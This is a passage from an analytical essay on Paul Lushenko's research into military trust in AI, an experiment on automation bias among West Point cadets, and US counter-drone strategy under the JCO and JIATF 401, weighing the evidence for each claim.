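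The scenarios varied whether commanders had to be nearly certain or only reasonably certain of avoiding civilian casualties, and whether the strikes took place in a declared theatre of war, such as Iraq, or an undeclared one, such as Yemen. The chaplains rated separately how rightful the strikes were, how legal they were, and how much they supported them. Asking about rightfulness and legality separately improved on Lushenko's earlier surveys of the public.

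Chaplains gave their highest ratings to strikes under the strict standard in a declared theatre, about 7 per cent above the control group's ratings for both rightfulness and legality. In an undeclared theatre, legality ratings fell by about 20 per cent under either standard. Rightfulness ratings fell by 18 per cent under the looser standard and by 8 per cent under the strict one, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. So when commanders took great care over civilians, chaplains doubted that a strike outside a declared war was legal but did not clearly think it wrong.

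The wording probably produced some of the doubt about legality. The chaplains read that the United Nations had not sanctioned the undeclared theatres, which strongly suggests that the strikes are legally dubious. They also read that these theatres had no American troops on the ground, so it isn't clear which detail they were reacting to. Their judgments of legality and morality mostly agreed, so Lushenko's remark on the podcast that the two can diverge "quite widely" applies to particular cases. Female chaplains rated strikes as less legal, but this finding is best ignored because women made up 2 per cent of the sample, or about six people.

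The chaplains' support for the strict battlefield strikes was also weaker than their belief that the strikes were rightful or legal. Lushenko and Carter compare this to the officers' support for AI they don't trust, but this mismatch is in the opposite direction. The chaplains were reluctant to support something they considered permissible, perhaps because they thought it would be counterproductive.

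### Measuring decisions

Unlike these surveys, which ask people for their opinions, a study by Kahn and colleagues observed what people did. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets had to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

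Automation bias means relying too much on a machine, measured here as switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Cadets did this in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In a model restricted to trials where the advice was wrong, the figures are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. The young members of the public barely reacted to that information.

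Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion (rejecting correct advice from a machine), at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These percentages do not seem to measure that. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce (236 cadets × 5 aircraft × 4/9). The count therefore seems to include trials where the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting advice were already right and had nothing to change.

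The result on automation bias is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training in its headline, although the experiment didn't vary training. The cadets took part three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. They were also far better at the task, with practice scores of 77 per cent against the public's 52 per cent, and people who are sure of an answer have less reason to drop it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they couldn't adjust for the three-year gap. Kahn and colleagues write that they can't prove training caused the difference.

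The finding most relevant to Lushenko's research is that stated trust in AI did not match behavior. Kahn and colleagues also gave both groups a questionnaire about trust in AI, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. Yet the cadets followed the AI's bad advice less than half as often as the public did. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, and by that definition the aircraft task comes closer to measuring trust than his own ratings do. Kahn and colleagues suggest running similar experiments on mid- and late-career officers, the people Lushenko was teaching at Carlisle.

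## Counter-drone strategy and public argument

Lushenko was still teaching at Carlisle when he began publicly advising the military on how to stop drones. In *Getting “Left-of-Launch” in the Counter-Drone Fight* (2024), he and Caitlin Lee, who worked at the research organisation RAND, argued that the US government concentrated too much on drones already in flight. They wrote that shooting down or jamming drones one by one leaves the initiative to the attacker and uses up costly munitions designed for other targets.

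Lushenko and Lee proposed acting "left of launch", or before takeoff, against the suppliers, factories and trainers behind the drones. The Islamic State, for instance, had acquired drone technology from 16 companies in seven countries. They suggested slipping counterfeit parts with trackers into these supply chains, attacking the drones' software, and getting companies to report suspicious purchases, such as bulk orders of thermal cameras. They also proposed striking drone makers where political leaders were willing.

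This is close to what Hardy and Lushenko called leverage in 2012, when they wanted to target an insurgent network's financiers and explosives. Lushenko and Lee recommend the Rangers' intelligence battalion, where Lushenko had served, as one of the units for the job. The plan works better against organised groups than against a lone attacker with a shop-bought quadcopter. Even organised groups may only be delayed. The article describes how the Houthis in Yemen, cut off from Iranian-made drones in 2021, reportedly cast fibreglass copies of the airframes.

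### From the JCO to JIATF 401

Lushenko and Lee addressed their advice to the Joint Counter-Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Office (JCO), through which the Army led counter-drone work for all the armed services. By June 2025 Lushenko was its chief strategist and director of future studies and wargaming, according to War Room, the Army War College's online journal. On the journal's podcast, he discussed the office's work on doctrine, training and policy, and said the aim was to combine lethal and non-lethal defences to stop a drone as far away as possible.

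In August 2025 the Pentagon replaced the JCO with JIATF 401 to improve cooperation between the military and other federal agencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s New Counter-Drone Task Force to Arm Future ACE Airmen*. An official statement in The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* also lists broader authorities, more flexible funding and faster purchasing. Cooperation matters because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for civilian air traffic, and the person flying a drone over an American base may be in a local police force's jurisdiction.

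The task force's director, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, described its work in a June 2026 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point. He reports directly to the deputy secretary of war. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) His staff test and buy equipment, and handle the permissions, radio frequencies and training that troops need to use it. Ross expects the task force to be temporary and to hand its functions back to the services and regional commands.

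Lushenko explained the task force's strategy on *Beyond Admiring the Problem*, a War Room podcast released in December 2025. He named three lines of effort: "enhancing warfighter lethality", defending the homeland, and joint training. The first means giving troops better counter-drone weapons and tactics, which the task force has since tried out in the war with Iran. To defend the homeland, it has surveyed all 1,954 miles of the southern border to decide where to put sensors. Training includes a joint counter-drone school and, since July 2026, a handbook that the Department of War says gives everyone a common vocabulary.

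An early exercise, Operation Clear Horizon, shows why the task force put so much effort into coordination. In September 2025, the exercise tested the services' counter-drone equipment in one place against drones of several sizes. Soldiers who had recently worked on the problem in Ukraine and eastern Poland played the enemy. Some drones were steered by radio and others through a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam. The exercise exposed gaps in the defences and poor coordination among sensors, weapons and operators. In March 2026, the department awarded an $87 million contract for a common command system.

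Ross also concluded that the military needed more ways to attack the "physics of flight". Jamming works well on commercial drones but less well on modified ones. But every drone has a body that sensors can detect and some means of staying in the air, so an interceptor can still find it and knock it down. Public accounts credit this work to the task force as a whole, so Lushenko's own contribution is hard to judge.

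He was still its chief strategist in July 2026, according to War Room's author page. The Potomac Officers Club biography also lists him as a professorial lecturer at George Washington University, a senior fellow at Cornell's Tech Policy Institute and its Institute of Politics and Global Affairs, and a non-resident expert at RegulatingAI, an AI policy organisation. His George Washington University post is part-time, and he teaches a course there on US special operations.

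The Potomac Officers Club lists Lushenko as an assistant professor at the War College, while War Room lists him as an adjunct. Adjunct is more likely to be current, since War Room belongs to the college and he now has a demanding job elsewhere. He held his last operational post in Afghanistan, the subject of his third book, *Afghanistan and International Relations* (2025).

### Defending some places instead of the whole sky

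*How to Protect the United States Against Drones* (Lushenko and Amoroso, 2026) gives the fullest account of Lushenko's views on counter-drone strategy. It responds to a December 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article by Theodore Bunzel and Tom Donilon, who wanted Congress to appoint a small commission to study the drone threat for 12 months. They also called for better countermeasures and tighter control of airspace.

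Lushenko and Amoroso reply that a year is too long to wait. In December 2023 dozens of drones disrupted Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia and forced the Air Force to move its F-22 fighters. The military recorded several hundred drone detections at more than 100 bases in 2024, and reported incursions at American football stadiums rose from 1,300 in 2021 to 2,300 in 2024.

These numbers show that drones are flying where they shouldn't, but they don't measure how many of the operators were hostile. The United States had more than a million registered drones at the end of 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), and most flights are legal. Lushenko and Amoroso also cite the mysterious sightings over New Jersey in late 2024. According to War Room's summary of Lushenko's June 2025 interview, some of the "mystery craft" reported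 that winter were later traced to sources including research the FAA had authorised.

The evidence of deliberate attacks is stronger, but it comes from abroad. Three drones attacked a prosecutor's office in Tijuana, on the Mexican side of the border, in October 2025, and an Iranian salvo killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026. It is reasonable to prepare for such attacks at home before one happens. But a commission need not delay those preparations, and Bunzel and Donilon asked for countermeasures as well as study. *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the task force itself asked the intelligence agencies for assessments of real-world threats.

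Their second argument, that buying equipment will not be enough, is more convincing. Cost is part of the problem. The notes to Lushenko's interview on At the Water's Edge compare $1 million missiles with $10,000 drones. Cheaper interceptors would help, but a guard also needs to know whose drone it is and whether the law allows anyone to stop it. Lushenko and Amoroso point to new guidance that lets commanders act against drones beyond a base's fence, including drones they judge to be spying. A Pentagon inspector general had found the earlier policies unclear and inconsistent, which independently supports this part of their case.

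Ross made a similar point about the southern border, saying that patrol leaders there would ask for a mobile device showing what headquarters can already see before they asked for a new interceptor. The Department of Transportation has also moved towards closer coordination, announcing in November 2026 a joint process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology.

Lushenko and Amoroso then argue that the country should stop trying to defend everything. They compare drones to cars. After the Model T went on sale, governments gradually introduced safety standards, licences and traffic laws, and put barriers around vulnerable buildings, rather than trying to secure every road. Under their proposal, the most important and exposed sites would get the best counter-drone systems, while other power plants, stadiums and data centres would harden their buildings, hide what they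 could from above and rehearse their response.

The comparison is useful because it allows for some risk in return for letting people fly, but it is less reassuring about deliberate attacks. A drone can fly over a barrier, and remote identification, which they liken to a driver's licence, mostly helps with people who obey the rules. Finding the operator is therefore very important, and Ross described a team that had done so at a military base within the previous day.

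Lushenko and Amoroso write that they have a "vested interest" in the task force's success. The essay carries the usual disclaimer that the views are their own and not the government's, but they are still judging their own organisation. Their position is more helpful for explaining how things work, such as why a commander hesitates to stop a drone just outside the fence, than for judging whether the task force is succeeding. Most of the achievements they list are contracts, new rules and purchases, including nearly $13 million spent through an online marketplace for counter-drone equipment. These show activity rather than results, and the two officers acknowledge that it is too early to assess the full effect. In August 2026, *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force* (Vincent and Wilkinson, 2026) reported that there was still "a ton of work to do".

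Lushenko has criticised policy while serving in the Army. In the 2024 article, he and Lee called the American response to the Houthis' drones "ad hoc and tactical". The 2026 essay is much more favourable to the government, but much had changed by then, including the creation of the task force.

### How much AI will change war

Lushenko doubts that new technology changes war as deeply as its promoters expect. In the 2026 article on his officer survey, he distinguishes the character of war (how people fight) from its nature (why they fight). He argues that AI may be changing war's character, but that war remains a clash of wills over aims that political leaders set. Success still depends on whether a country will sacrifice lives and money for those aims, which he considers a moral judgment that only human leaders can make. He therefore advises policymakers to expect less of AI and to prepare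 for it to disappoint them.

Ross also says that drones are changing the character of combat, not its nature. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, sees a revolution in the way Ukraine is changing military doctrine. Doctrine concerns how armies fight, so he and Lushenko could both be right about the nature of war. They disagree about how much fighting has changed, and the distinction between "how" and "why" can't settle that, because a weapon could decide who wins without changing the purpose of war.

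The officer survey can't settle it either, because it measured trust in AI, not what AI can do. Lushenko cites other studies in which AI made worse decisions than people, or in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Those studies date from 2024 and 2025, and AI has improved quickly since, so they are weak evidence of what it will do in the next war.

His call for more testing is better supported. He is particularly concerned with decision-support tools in intelligence and logistics, which analyse information or suggest options to the people in charge. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) examined Donovan, a generative AI system for military use, and found that it lacked computational and geospatial reasoning, a serious fault in a tool for planning where troops should go. Newer models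 may not have that fault, but the Army has to test them to find out. Wilcox and Pfaff warn against both underusing and overselling the technology, and compare its arrival to that of tanks and aeroplanes.

Lushenko also welcomes the declaration on responsible military AI that the Biden administration announced in February 2023, and he wants leaders to explain where American policy on autonomous weapons agrees with international law and where it departs from it. Officers in his survey trusted regulated technology more, so he thinks such explanations could raise their trust. But the survey tested regulation, not explanations of it, and explaining where policy departs from the law might lower trust. That could still be a good outcome, because Lushenko himself warns that trust can amount to over-reliance, and leaders should want soldiers to trust a system only as far as is warranted.

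According to Lushenko's 2024 summary, advocates of AI weapons expect teams of people and machines to keep the United States ahead of its enemies and to fight more justly, because AI should reduce harm to civilians. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, imagined a future in which "soldiers could sip coffee in their offices" while AI managed the robots. Lushenko objects that these advocates take soldiers' trust for granted. His survey of officers supports this objection, although their cautious trust gives little reason to think they would refuse to use such systems.

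He also says his results contradict T. X. Hammes of the National Defense University and David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, who by his account treat moral concerns as fairly unimportant to whether the military should adopt "killer robots". The results show that officers care a great deal about civilian deaths. They also suggest that the Pentagon would lose some of its officers' trust if it ignored those concerns, though they can't show how much weight it should give them.

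The argument for speed now has the support of Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, who has called for more risk-taking to create an "AI-first" force, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, attributes the American problem to institutions, not technology. He argues that adversaries with fewer resources have had to make choices that produce deadlier weapons than well-funded Western procurement does. If he is right, slow purchasing does harm in war that Lushenko's advice about AI largely leaves out.

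Lushenko and Amoroso praise the Bumblebee, a small drone that attacks other drones, for reaching operational testing in months instead of years. Ross says that it uses automatic target recognition and software that helps guide the final attack, so the task force is moving quickly with an AI-enabled weapon. This is compatible with Lushenko's caution about decision-support tools, because testers can count how many drones an interceptor hits but have no comparable way to score advice about an enemy government's intentions.
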